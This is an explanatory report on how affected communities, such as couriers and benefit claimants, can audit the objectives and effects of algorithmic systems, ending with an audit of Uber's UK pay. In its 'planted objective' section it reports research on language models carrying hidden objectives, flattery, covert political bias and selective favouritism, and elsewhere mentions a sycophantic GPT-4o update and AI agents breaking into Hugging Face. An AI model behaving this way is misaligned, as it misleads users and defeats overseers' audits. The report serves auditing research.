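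Computer scientists call this task inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, which scores each step a system might take, and the system learns to maximise the total. In the inverse problem, an observer tries to recover the reward function from the system's behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, even when the observer knows what the system would do in every situation.

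*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives three reasons why an observer may be unable to identify a system's objective from its behaviour. First, if every action earns the same reward, any behaviour is optimal, so that reward function fits whatever the observer sees. Second, multiplying all the rewards by ten changes no decision. Third, the observer may never have seen a situation in which two candidate objectives call for different actions. Only the third should worry an affected community much, since a delivery platform, for example, is unlikely to reward every action equally.

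### Choosing between trips

Suppose a platform is deciding which of two trips to offer a driver. Trip X pays the driver 10 and the platform 5, while trip Y pays the driver 8 and the platform 3. The platform offers X. The driver might conclude that the platform maximises drivers' pay, but a platform that cared only about its own margin would also have offered X. A thousand more observations would not show which goal the platform has if the trip that paid the driver more was always more profitable for the platform too.

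If the platform can also offer trip W, which pays the driver 7 and gives the platform a margin of 8, a platform that maximises pay still offers X, and one that maximises margin offers W. A platform between these two maximises pay + λ × margin, where λ is how many units of the driver's pay it treats as equal to one unit of its margin.

| Trip | Driver's pay | Platform's margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
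| X | 10 | 5 | 10 + 5λ |
| Y | 8 | 3 | 8 + 3λ |
| W | 7 | 8 | 7 + 8λ |

X beats Y for any λ of zero or more, so a driver can't learn from that choice how the platform weighs the two interests. W beats X only if 7 + 8λ is greater than 10 + 5λ, which means λ is greater than 1. A driver who sees the platform choose W over X can therefore tell that it puts more weight on its own margin than on the driver's pay, but not how much more, because λ could be 1.1 or 100.

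Cases where interests conflict are informative because each gives a bound on λ, and further conflicts can narrow the range. Suppose the platform also passes over a trip that pays the driver 4 and the platform 9. W beats that trip only if λ is less than 3, so λ must lie between 1 and 3, and the platform is not maximising its margin alone.

Even these bounds depend on the formula being right. If W serves a customer who has already waited half an hour, a platform that also tries to reduce waiting times might choose it with λ well below 1. The platform may also have misjudged what a trip would earn. Averaging over many trips reduces the effect of random mistakes, but it doesn't correct for a consideration that the formula leaves out. In practice, a driver sees the trip on offer but usually not the platform's margin or the trips it rejected, so the driver can't compare the offer with the alternatives.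 Pooling trip records, as drivers did to audit Uber, can supply some of this missing information.

### How much more evidence helps

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about a system's objective remains with unlimited data. It treats a source of evidence as a function *f* that turns the true objective *R* into observations. If *f*(*R*₁) = *f*(*R*₂), no amount of data from that source can distinguish *R*₁ from *R*₂. For example, a delivery robot can take the same route whether its designer rewards it only for arriving or rewards it for every metre of progress and deducts the same amount for every metre back.

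This ambiguity is often harmless. If every objective that fits the evidence leads to the same decisions, someone who only wants to predict those decisions can use any of them. But conditions may change, and Skalse and colleagues prove that two objectives can fit the old behaviour equally well and still differ to any extent on actions whose consequences have changed. (The proof assumes that rewards depend on what an action leads to, and not just on the action.) A platform with λ = 0.5 and one with λ = 2 behave identically while every choice resembles X against Y, but differently once trips like W appear.

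Varied data therefore helps outsiders more than extra data of the same kind. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that observers can resolve much of the ambiguity about a system's objective by watching it pursue that objective in sufficiently different environments. The result covers systems that choose with a particular kind of randomness, so it is only a rough guide to real platforms. Still, a group of drivers would probably learn more from records from several cities, or from before and after a change in fees, than from another month of the same data.

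Economists have tried a similar inference on PROGRESA, a welfare programme that gave cash to poor families in Mexico. A programme may put one household ahead of another because that household will benefit more or because policymakers favour it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, point out that policymakers can therefore have a rule favouring the poor if they care more about the poor, if they care equally about everyone and the poor benefit more, or even if they care more about the rich but the poor benefit much more.

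To separate these, the researchers used experimental data to estimate how much each household gained in consumption, child health and school attendance. They then calculated which weights on different households would produce the programme's actual ranking. Indigenous households were more likely to get a place, but they benefited so much more that the ranking was consistent with giving them 11.7 per cent less weight than other households. Anyone who looked only at enrolment would have wrongly concluded that the programme gave them more weight.

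The method needs a lot of data, including an experiment that covers people the programme would normally exclude. It also treats any outcome the analyst leaves out as worthless to the policymaker. If the analyst leaves out race, racial favouritism can show up as a preference for people at certain income levels. The method finds the weights that would justify the policy, which are useful to know but don't prove what anyone intended.

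### What each kind of access can settle

Most patients and drivers see only the decisions that happen to reach them. An auditor with "black-box" access can submit cases of their own choosing and see the outputs, and so can construct a conflict like X against W instead of waiting for one. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every auditor should have at least this level of access, because the results concern the actual system and the auditor can try situations that have not yet come up. They also say that black-box access cannot show what developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

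Outputs are better evidence for some questions than for others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated audits, varying how much of the model the auditor could see, the number of queries allowed and the computing power available. Queries and computing power mattered more than seeing inside the model when the auditor was estimating the gap between its average predictions for two groups. Seeing inside was decisive, however, for detecting whether a developer had reported the model's real answers. Both tests used small models trained for the purpose, so the results may not hold exactly for a welfare office's software.

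Back-end records include the inputs the system received, the scores it gave and the options it rejected. Outsiders who have these records can solve the trip problem by calculation, because the records contain both the alternatives and the margins. Obermeyer and colleagues used such records to trace the racial gap in the health-care algorithm to its use of cost. The records also cover people who never learned that a system had assessed them. However, they omit anything that wasn't logged, and they don't show why someone chose the formula.

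A deployer can also attach conditions that make access to records much less useful. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices conducting the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues recount that the researchers had seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could redact anything not already public.

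Contracts and other documents are the best evidence of purpose. A contract can show who earns a commission or who pays if costs rise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists approval emails, escalation threads and decision logs among the records that AI companies could open to auditors. Those records could help distinguish an error from a conflict of interest. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) adds that documentation and internal test results help auditors target their own tests better. But a stated purpose may have little to do with what the software does. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) warns that an auditor with access only to written procedures can give assurance about a policy's intent but not its effectiveness.

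Published code may give outsiders only part of the answer. The best test is X's ranking system, because the company has voluntarily published much of its code. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines of code. They started from the timeline that users see and traced each decision back to its source, discarding code that the live system no longer reached. In 13 places they could trace no further because the published code relied on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. For example, the code multiplies the scores of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by 0.75 by default, but X can override that value in the live system. The parts that decide how to filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs.

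X released a new version of its algorithm's source code in January 2026 and promised an update with notes every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Some of those gaps may therefore have closed. In August, X published new ranking weights.

A trained model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it learned from data. Cen and Alur explain that weights let an auditor examine the exact model in use, whereas the same training data or procedure could have produced many models that behave differently. However, nobody can read a model's aim directly from its weights, and the weights don't record the developers' reasoning.

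Internal performance targets are the figures managers use to judge whether a change is an improvement. They are probably the best guide to what a system will become, since a change that hurts the main target is unlikely to launch. Facebook judged its reshare fix by such a target, which no test of the feed's outputs could have revealed. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of how Facebook trained its feed might have pushed the company to justify the extra weight it gave emoji reactions. That weighting caused problems that Facebook did not detect until 2019.

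An outsider who knows a system's target still doesn't know whether the system meets it. Most organisations also have several targets, and a list of them doesn't show which one takes priority when they conflict. To learn that, an outsider needs to see decisions in which the targets conflicted.

### Test accounts, paired tests and before-and-after comparisons

Outsiders have to create informative cases or find them. They can create them with test accounts, which researchers call "sock puppets". The auditor programs several accounts to behave like users, varies one thing, such as location or what the account clicks on, and records what the system does. This gives good control over the comparison. But a new account lacks a real user's years of history, the platform's terms may forbid fake accounts, and a fake account can't do physical work such as driving a taxi. Auditors can instead ask real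 users to share what they see, as Milli and colleagues did with their browser extension for Twitter.

Paired tests come from research on discrimination. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes the classic version, in which two very similar testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord. A single pair proves little, so researchers repeat the test many times. Two couriers, one who usually accepts low offers and one who usually refuses them, could do the same by waiting at the same corner with the same kind of vehicle and comparing their offers. Suppose their offers differ on 20 occasions and the courier who usually accepts gets the lower one 16 times. If their histories made no difference, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.2 per cent of the time.

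Cen and Alur compare this reasoning to a legal presumption. The auditor starts by assuming no difference, and anyone who claims there is one must produce strong enough evidence. The strength of evidence required determines how often auditors accuse innocent deployers. Even a clear result shows only that the couriers' histories, or something correlated with them, mattered, and not what the platform hoped to gain.

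Researchers can compare a system's output before and after a change that the deployer makes anyway. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that X cut the value of a predicted reply from 13.5 to 5.0 in its August 2026 weights. A researcher with feeds from July and September could check whether posts that provoke arguments had become less prominent. Such comparisons are difficult because other things change in the meantime, as they did in the English hospital pilot.

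A comparison group helps outsiders separate a system's effect from other changes. If couriers' hourly pay falls from 15 to 13 in a city that adopts a new pay system, and from 15 to 14 in a similar city that does not, the new system accounts for a fall of 1, not 2, provided that pay in the two cities would otherwise have moved together. That assumption is the weak point, and the best check on it is whether pay moved together in earlier years.

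### Hunting for a planted objective

Auditors who examine a real deployer seldom find out whether they identified the right objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues avoided this problem by planting an objective in a language model and asking four teams to find it. The model aimed to do whatever it believed would score highly with a reward model, which is software that grades answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the same model that acted on dozens of invented flaws in reward models, from a liking for recipes with chocolate to an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. An auditor could easily notice the odd recipes without discovering the aim that also produced the bad medical advice.

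Three of the four teams found the objective. Goyal and colleagues point out that these three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model requests and read its replies. This suggests that access matters, but only one team worked from outside, and it may have been unlucky or less skilled. The result also doesn't show whether the weights or the training data helped more.

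Researchers have since used AI agents as auditors, because agents can repeat the game many times without remembering the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an agent won the game in 13 per cent of attempts, and in 42 per cent when the researchers pooled the findings of many agents. Searching the training data was important to winning, as were interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then built a tool that translates those calculations into ordinary sentences. Agents that used it could identify the objective without seeing any training data. However, the translations sometimes contain made-up details, and auditors need the model's weights to build the tool.

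*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify behaviours planted in 56 models. Each model had one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. When the agent could only chat with a model, it identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs. With the best extra tool, which used a second model to write many varied prompts, it succeeded in 58.0 per cent. Tools that looked inside the models did worse. The test was lenient, since the agent knew there was something to find and only one of its ten guesses had to be right. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across all the tools was 22.2 per cent. The agent ran on a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better.

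These results conflict less than they seem to. Most of the behaviours in *AuditBench* are visible in what a model does, whereas Marks and colleagues asked for the underlying cause of various quirks. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool helped agents connect the quirks to an underlying aim but did not help them find significantly more quirks. Examining a model's internals is probably most useful for explaining why it behaves as it does, and tests that rely on outputs alone can miss an underlying aim.

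One of the behaviours planted in *AuditBench* was to give only positive feedback to researchers at one company and treat everyone else normally. The auditing agent that could only chat with the model rarely noticed this behaviour. A general-purpose test by outside experts could also overlook how a system treats a particular group, such as claimants who write in a second language. The people affected are well placed to suggest a test for this.

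### Is it enough to know the effects?

For many purposes, a community doesn't need to know a system's objective. Drivers want decent pay and patients want to be seen on time, and if a system is failing them it should change, whatever it was maximising. People could object to the longer waits that scheduling software gave Black patients without establishing the clinic's motives. Evidence of effects also reveals unintended harms, which a published objective would not. Simulations by Goyal and colleagues suggest that outsiders can measure a gap between groups without seeing inside a model, so a community with little money should usually start by measuring effects.

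Before a system is in use, though, it has no effects to measure. An auditor can run made-up cases through it, but that won't show what staff will do with the scores, which mattered more than the scores themselves in the case of missed appointments. Waiting until after deployment to audit can also delay remedies and let harm spread, as *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes. At the planning stage, the contract and the chosen target may be the best evidence available.

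Updates cause a similar problem. Measurements of X's feed from spring 2026 reflect a formula that gave replies far more weight than the one X published in August. A change in the objective may also have no visible effect at first. If a platform raises λ from 0.5 to 2 during a busy month when the best-paid trips are also the most profitable, drivers will notice nothing until demand falls and the best-paid trips are no longer the most profitable. Communities that judge a system by its effects therefore have to keep measuring them, or get the deployer to tell them when the objective changes.

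Knowing the effect may also not be enough to choose a remedy. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking formula in a simulation based on posts about the 2024 US election. Posts from unreliable sources got extra exposure because the formula adds up predicted reactions, so many likes and reposts can make up for a lack of replies. Changing the weights on the reactions had little effect on this extra exposure or increased it. The extra exposure shrank when the formula required a minimum level of predicted replies and quotations before fully counting the other reactions. The live system may respond differently, but a campaigner who knew only that unreliable posts were spreading could easily have demanded the wrong change, such as a higher weight on replies.

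## How can a community turn its own needs into a test?

A community can turn a complaint into evidence by first agreeing on what its members need, what they will count, and what result would mean the system is failing them. They then have to gather records, find something to compare them with, and say how uncertain the answer is. The table applies these steps to two invented groups: couriers who think an app update has cut their pay, and benefit claimants whose payments keep changing.

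| Step | Couriers | Benefit claimants |
|---|---|---|
| State the need | A decent living from the time the job takes up | A predictable income that covers the rent |
| Choose an indicator | Pay per hour logged in, minus fuel | Months in which the benefit drops although the wage has not changed |
| Agree what counts as failure | An average fall of £1 an hour or more | More than one such month in 20 |
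| Gather records | Pay statements from eight weeks before the update and eight weeks after | Payslips and benefit statements |
| Compare | The same couriers before and after | People paid monthly and people paid every four weeks |
| Report uncertainty | A range for the average fall | A range for the share of bad months, and how many people declined to take part |

The group should agree on what counts as failure before anyone looks at the records. Otherwise, members may be tempted to choose whichever threshold the records happen to cross, and the deployer will point this out. It also helps to state the need before asking what data exist, because many deployers end up with a convenient proxy by starting from the available data.

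### How an indicator can miss the need

Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that many of the harms blamed on automated systems arise because a proxy does not match what it is meant to measure. A community's own indicator can have the same mismatch.

Jacobs and Wallach discuss Universal Credit, a UK benefit that depends on the claimant's earnings. The system added up wages over a one-month period that began just after the person submitted their claim. Someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could appear to have earned £2,000 in a month and lose benefit in May, even though both payments were recorded correctly. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have caught the problem by checking whether a claimant's measured income stayed the same whatever day the period began. A claimants' group could do this check itself with a few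 payslips and a calendar.

This checks reliability, meaning that similar inputs give similar results. Jacobs and Wallach also describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whose score, from a model based on pupils' test results, went from 6 out of 100 one year to 96 the next. Teaching ability is very unlikely to change that much in a year.

A reliable indicator can still measure the wrong thing, so a group also has to consider validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide this into several questions and treat the answers as a matter of degree. For the couriers' hourly pay, the most useful questions are probably these:

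- Does the indicator include everything that matters? Pay per delivery leaves out fuel and also waiting, which drivers may count as working time even if the platform does not.
- Does it agree with other measures of the same thing, such as the money that reaches couriers' bank accounts?
- Does it pick up something else? Hourly pay could rise because couriers have given up on quiet afternoons, even though they take home less each week.
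- What would happen if people acted on it? A platform under pressure to raise the hourly figure could log couriers out whenever demand was low.

Satisfaction ratings are easy to collect, but they can be high even when a system fails to meet people's needs. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students reported on their use of ChatGPT. Their average satisfaction was 4.19 out of 5, although they said 23.1 per cent of their tasks had failed.

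### An audit led by people without technical training

Experts test for the problems they think of. They can miss harms if they lack the relevant cultural knowledge or experience, according to *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022). In 2020, for example, Twitter users found that the site's automatic image cropping tended to focus on white faces and on women. Lam, Pan and colleagues write in *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel* that Twitter had apparently tested for racial and gender bias before launch and found none.

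Going from noticing something odd to testing a whole system takes a lot of work, because someone may have to label thousands of outputs. In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) built a tool called IndieLabel to reduce that work and tried it on Perspective API, software that rates how toxic online comments are. Publishers use Perspective to flag comments for a moderator or reject them automatically.

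Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the procedure. The auditor rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Some of the comments are borderline cases, where opinions are most informative. In about 30 seconds, the tool learns to predict how that person would rate a much larger set, using collaborative filtering, the technique film sites use to predict your taste from people who rated films as you did. The auditor then picks a topic, sees where Perspective disagrees with their predicted ratings, looks through the examples and writes a report for the developer. An audit of several topics takes about half an hour.

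Seventeen people without technical training tried the tool. Working independently, they found problems that experts had already documented and others that had received little attention. Perspective missed veiled hate that perpetuates stigma, and it flagged slurs that marginalised communities had reclaimed.

This is good evidence that people can direct a large test without knowing how to program, but weaker evidence that a community could do the same with a welfare office's software, because the participants had a finished tool, a system anyone can query, and training data showing how individual raters had scored each comment. The tool also predicts opinions rather than collecting them, so an auditor has to check the examples before relying on them. Seventeen people can show that a problem exists, but not how many others share their concern.

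### When separate reports form a pattern

Someone who applies for a loan or claims a benefit usually gets one decision and can't tell whether a refusal was bad luck or part of a pattern. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find out from people's own reports. It requires a reference population, meaning everyone who could have reported, such as all the applicants to one bank. If women over 50 make up 10 per cent of applicants but 30 per cent of complaints, something may be wrong.

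A count of complaints is hard to interpret without a reference population. In an example involving chatbots and self-harm, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that total harm was rising but use was rising much faster, so the systems seemed to be getting safer per use.

In the notation of Dai and colleagues, μ⁰ is a group's share of the reference population and μ is its share of reports. The test looks for evidence that

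μ > βμ⁰

where β is the degree of over-representation that would cause concern. With β = 2, women over 50 would trigger an alarm only if their share of reports were convincingly above 20 per cent.

Reports arrive one at a time, and people will want to check after each one. Repeated checking with an ordinary statistical test makes a false alarm increasingly likely. One of Dai and colleagues' methods avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a series of bets. Each group starts with a stake of 1, which grows when a report comes from that group and shrinks when it comes from anyone else. For women over 50, a moderate bet would multiply the stake by 1.4 after a report from the group and by 0.9 after any other. If the group's true share of reports is 20 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1, so the stake does not grow on average.

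A stake that does not grow on average has at most a 1 in 290 chance of ever reaching 290. If there are 29 groups and the alarm is set at 290, the chance of ever wrongly flagging any of them is therefore at most 29/290, or 10 per cent, however often people check. If the women actually submit half of the reports, their stake will typically pass 290 after about 50 reports. (The full method adjusts the size of the bets as it goes along.)

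Dai and colleagues tested this on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Doctors now know that the risk is higher in young men. The researchers divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, set β at 2, and replayed the reports in the order they arrived. The betting method flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. This may have been faster than the studies that first identified the pattern. But the researchers knew which side effect to look for, and they had to estimate each group's share of vaccinations from separate figures for age and sex.

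Their second test used 2019 mortgage applications to three large US lenders. The harm was being refused a loan despite having low debts relative to income. No reporting system existed, so the researchers simulated one for 115 groups defined by race, sex and age. When everyone who had been refused submitted a report, and β was 1.2, the betting method took an average of 519 reports to flag a group. The first group it flagged suffered the harm 1.65 times as often as the average applicant. With β raised to 1.8, the method needed 9,977 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it later, which the method allows.

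### Unequal willingness to report

The 10 per cent guarantee covers only over-representation among reports, which can also occur because a group's members complain more readily. Dai and colleagues allow for this with a number *b*, the largest factor by which any group's ratio of reports to actual harm could exceed the average ratio. A group that passes the test must suffer harm at least β/*b* times as often as average. If β is 1.75 and no group over-reports by more than 25 per cent, the group's risk is at least 1.75/1.25 = 1.4 times the average.

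*b* can't be determined from the reports alone, and a wrong guess can invalidate the conclusion. In the mortgage simulation where everyone who was refused a loan complained, one group's ratio was 2.3 times the average. With *b* = 2.3 and β = 1.8, the guaranteed minimum is 0.78, so the group could be better off than most.

Duplicate reports can sometimes show whether a neighbourhood that sends few complaints has few problems or residents who seldom report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) studied complaints to city authorities about things such as damaged trees. Once one person has reported a fallen tree, the city knows the tree is there, so the rate of further reports shows how readily people in that area complain. For example, 40 further reports over a combined 400 days would give a rate of 0.1 a day, and so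 an average wait of ten days before anyone first reports a problem. In New York, people in downtown Manhattan reported similar problems at three times the rate of people in Queens. Rates were higher in neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and more white residents.

Couriers could use this method for an event that many of them experience at once, such as an app failure in one district. It would not work for a private event like a refused claim, because only one person can report it. In that case, a group would need to contact some people who did not complain and ask whether they had the same problem.

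Who runs a reporting system affects what comes of it. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) consider systems run by the company that operates the AI, by an organisation that uses it, or by an outsider such as a charity. A company can fix a problem directly but may ignore or hide it. An outsider is more independent but usually has to rely on publicity or legal action, and may run out of money. The authors want whoever runs the system to combine the reports and decide what result would lead to action. They contrast the US vaccine database, which officials monitor for unusual patterns, with a federal database of complaints about financial companies. Banks must reply to each complaint in that database, but the authors know of no enforcement or legislation that came from looking at the complaints together.

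Complaints on social media can work quickly, but they are a poor substitute for a test. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within days, after many users posted examples. Dai, Raji and colleagues point out that this problem affected almost everyone and made for entertaining posts, whereas posts about a fault that harms a few people may never spread. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses software to sort large numbers of such posts, but only to decide where to investigate.

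### How many people does a test need?

Reports are useful for finding out who is worse off. To estimate how much pay has fallen, the couriers need pay records. How many they need depends on the smallest fall they want to detect, how much pay varies, and how much risk of error they will accept.

Suppose they want to detect an average fall of £1 an hour. They accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall if it is real, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 on the standard bell curve. If the couriers compare the same people before and after the update, and individual changes in pay have a standard deviation of £3, the number they need is

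*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 3² / 1² ≈ 71.

If they instead compare two separate groups, such as couriers on the old and new versions of the app, they have to cope with all the ordinary differences between people. With a standard deviation of £4 in each group, the number is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 1² ≈ 251 in each group, or 502 altogether.

Following the same people requires far fewer participants, but the couriers would still need a comparison city without the update to separate its effects from other changes. If changes in pay vary as much in that city, the couriers would need about 142 people in each city.

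Halving the fall they want to detect would quadruple the number of people they need. A group that can recruit only 30 people for a before-and-after comparison could reliably detect a fall of about £1.53, but would often miss anything smaller. If the group finds no significant change, it should say that it could easily have missed a fall of £1, since the platform may otherwise present the result as proof that pay did not fall.

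Even 71 people give a fairly rough estimate. If their pay fell by an average of exactly £1, the 95 per cent range runs from about 30p to £1.70. They can say with some confidence that pay fell, but not that it fell by at least £1, the threshold they had agreed to call a failure. A group should therefore decide beforehand whether the estimate or the whole range has to reach the threshold.

### Why more volunteers may not help

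These calculations assume that the people in the test resemble everyone else, but volunteers often don't. According to research cited in *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024), people are more likely to hand over their Facebook data if they trust the researchers and distrust Facebook. *Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) adds that some people agree to donate data but don't manage to.

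If half of a platform's 10,000 couriers lost £1 an hour and the other half lost nothing, the true average loss is 50p an hour. If 30 per cent of those who lost money volunteer for a test, but only 10 per cent of the others do, the test will include 1,500 people who lost £1 and 500 who lost nothing. Their average loss is 75p. Recruiting twice as many people in the same proportions would narrow the margin of error, but the average would still be 75p.

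*Missing data as data* gives a formula for how much such a sample is worth. The effective sample size is the number of randomly chosen people who would give an equally accurate estimate, and it is approximately

*f*/(1 − *f*) × 1/ρ²

where *f* is the share of the population taking part and ρ is the correlation between taking part and the thing being measured. For the couriers, *f* is 0.2 and ρ is 0.25, so 2,000 volunteers are worth about as much as four couriers picked at random.

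The same thing happened with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, examined a Facebook survey that collected about 250,000 responses a week. By April 2021 its effective sample size was below 10, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). For a population of roughly 255 million adults, the formula gives a figure that low when the correlation is only about 0.01. A poll of 1,000 people came close to the official figures because the pollsters took care to make it representative, including by giving tablets to people who had no internet access.

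A small random sample from a membership list, with repeated attempts to reach everyone sampled, is often better than an open appeal. Many communities have no such list, but they can at least compare their volunteers with what they know about the whole group, such as age, district or hours worked, and adjust for differences. This adjustment won't correct for something nobody recorded, such as anger about a pay cut.

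Comparing people with their own past also helps, because a constant bias cancels out. If volunteers have always earned 50p more than other couriers, the change in their pay can still be an accurate estimate of the change for all couriers. But the bias does not cancel out if people join because their pay fell, as in the example above. Couriers can reduce this problem by recruiting before an update takes effect. They should also keep track of people who leave, because those with the largest losses may be the first to quit.

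### When the community disagrees

The people affected by a system may want different things from it. In the audits of Perspective, some participants objected to a slur for people with intellectual disabilities only when someone used it as an insult, while others wanted it removed altogether. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* found, in a survey of 17,280 people, that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic. A single standard based on the average answer would therefore allow some comments that these groups consider toxic.

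Suppose older couriers care most about steady hours while younger ones want high pay at peak times. A combined index would settle this dispute through its weights, as happened with need and cost in the care programme, perhaps without most couriers noticing. Jacobs and Wallach argue that such disputes are about values, and that people should debate them openly instead of burying them in a formula, where those most affected will find them harder to follow.

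A community often doesn't need to settle which of its needs matters most. Although a dispatch system has to rank trips by one score, a test can report several indicators side by side. The couriers could publish results for both hours and peak pay, with a separate failure threshold for each.

Averages can also hide losses to a minority, even when everyone agrees about what matters. If 80 couriers gain 50p an hour and 20 lose £2 an hour, the average change is zero. The group could instead decide that the system fails if any subgroup loses more than £1 an hour. The researchers who studied overbooking made a similar choice when they minimised the wait of whichever racial group waited longest.

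Testing subgroups separately requires more data, however. With five subgroups and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23 per cent. Reducing the chance to 1 per cent in each subgroup keeps the overall chance to 5 per cent, but the before-and-after test then needs about 106 people per subgroup instead of 71. The reporting method is also biased towards large groups. If two groups are over-represented by the same factor, it will usually flag the larger one first.

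Some minorities will always be too small for either method. If only a dozen couriers use wheelchair-accessible vehicles, for example, no statistical test is likely to detect a moderate fall in their pay. The community can still collect their records, interview them, and check whether the same rule caused the same loss in each case. It should list them in the results as a group too small to test, so that nobody mistakes the missing number for evidence that they are unharmed.

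## What have audits run by affected people found?

Drivers, delivery workers and survivors of domestic abuse have tested the systems that affect them, usually with help from researchers. Three of the best-documented audits concern pay, and a fourth concerns police protection in Spain. How much each one proves depends largely on what the auditors could compare their results with.

### Uber in the UK

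Uber originally calculated UK fares from distance and time, and kept a fixed share, first 20 per cent and later 25. It introduced dynamic pricing in London in early 2023, and in the rest of the country by that summer. The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary separately with the place, the hour, the risk of a cancellation and other factors that Uber does not disclose. Uber also removed passengers' fares from drivers' weekly reports and banned drivers from asking passengers what they had paid.

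*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed Uber's replies to subject access requests from 258 drivers, covering more than 1.5 million trips from 2016 to 2024. These requests are legal demands for a copy of the data a company holds about a person, and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, was already helping drivers make them. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files but no trip number linking payments to journeys, so the researchers matched them by time.

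Fifteen drivers discussed early graphs with a researcher and an organiser, and the drivers' suspicions shaped the audit's questions. Some thought the app sent them fewer jobs after they refused one. One driver had asked a passenger about a £64 fare and found that Uber had taken half. Several had noticed longer waits and blamed the recruitment of more drivers, since an extra driver on the road costs Uber nothing.

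The drivers also disagreed with Uber about what counts as work. Uber counts the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger. An employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. One driver called the tribunal's version on the graph "the real line". The audit therefore calculated pay both ways. From 2020 to 2024, drivers averaged £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition and £15.98 by the tribunal's, before fuel, insurance and maintenance costs.

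After adjustment for inflation, hourly pay was lower in the year after dynamic pricing on both definitions.

| Definition of working time | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All time logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Driving to or carrying a passenger | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |

The rough share of logged-in time that drivers spent on jobs, found by dividing the first row by the second, fell from 60 per cent to 53 per cent. About four-fifths of the fall in pay per logged-in hour therefore came from extra waiting, and a fifth from lower pay for driving. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers. The extra waiting makes it harder to blame the pricing formula for the whole loss, because waiting also depends on how many drivers Uber recruits and how many people want a ride.

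Uber had said that its share of fares was stable at 25 per cent. The audit confirmed this for the mean share but found that the median had risen to 29 per cent. Uber took more than half the fare on some trips and lost money on others. It also tended to take a larger percentage of expensive fares. If it kept 10 per cent of a £10 fare and 40 per cent of a £40 fare, its average percentage would still be 25, but it would have kept £17 of the £50 that passengers paid, or 34 per cent.

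Binns and colleagues calculate that Uber's revenue after paying the driver rose 38 per cent, from £8.47 to £11.70 per hour on a job. The earlier figure covers January 2020 to February 2022, which includes the worst of the pandemic. They say they adjusted drivers' pay for inflation but don't mention doing so for Uber's revenue, so rising prices may account for part of the increase.

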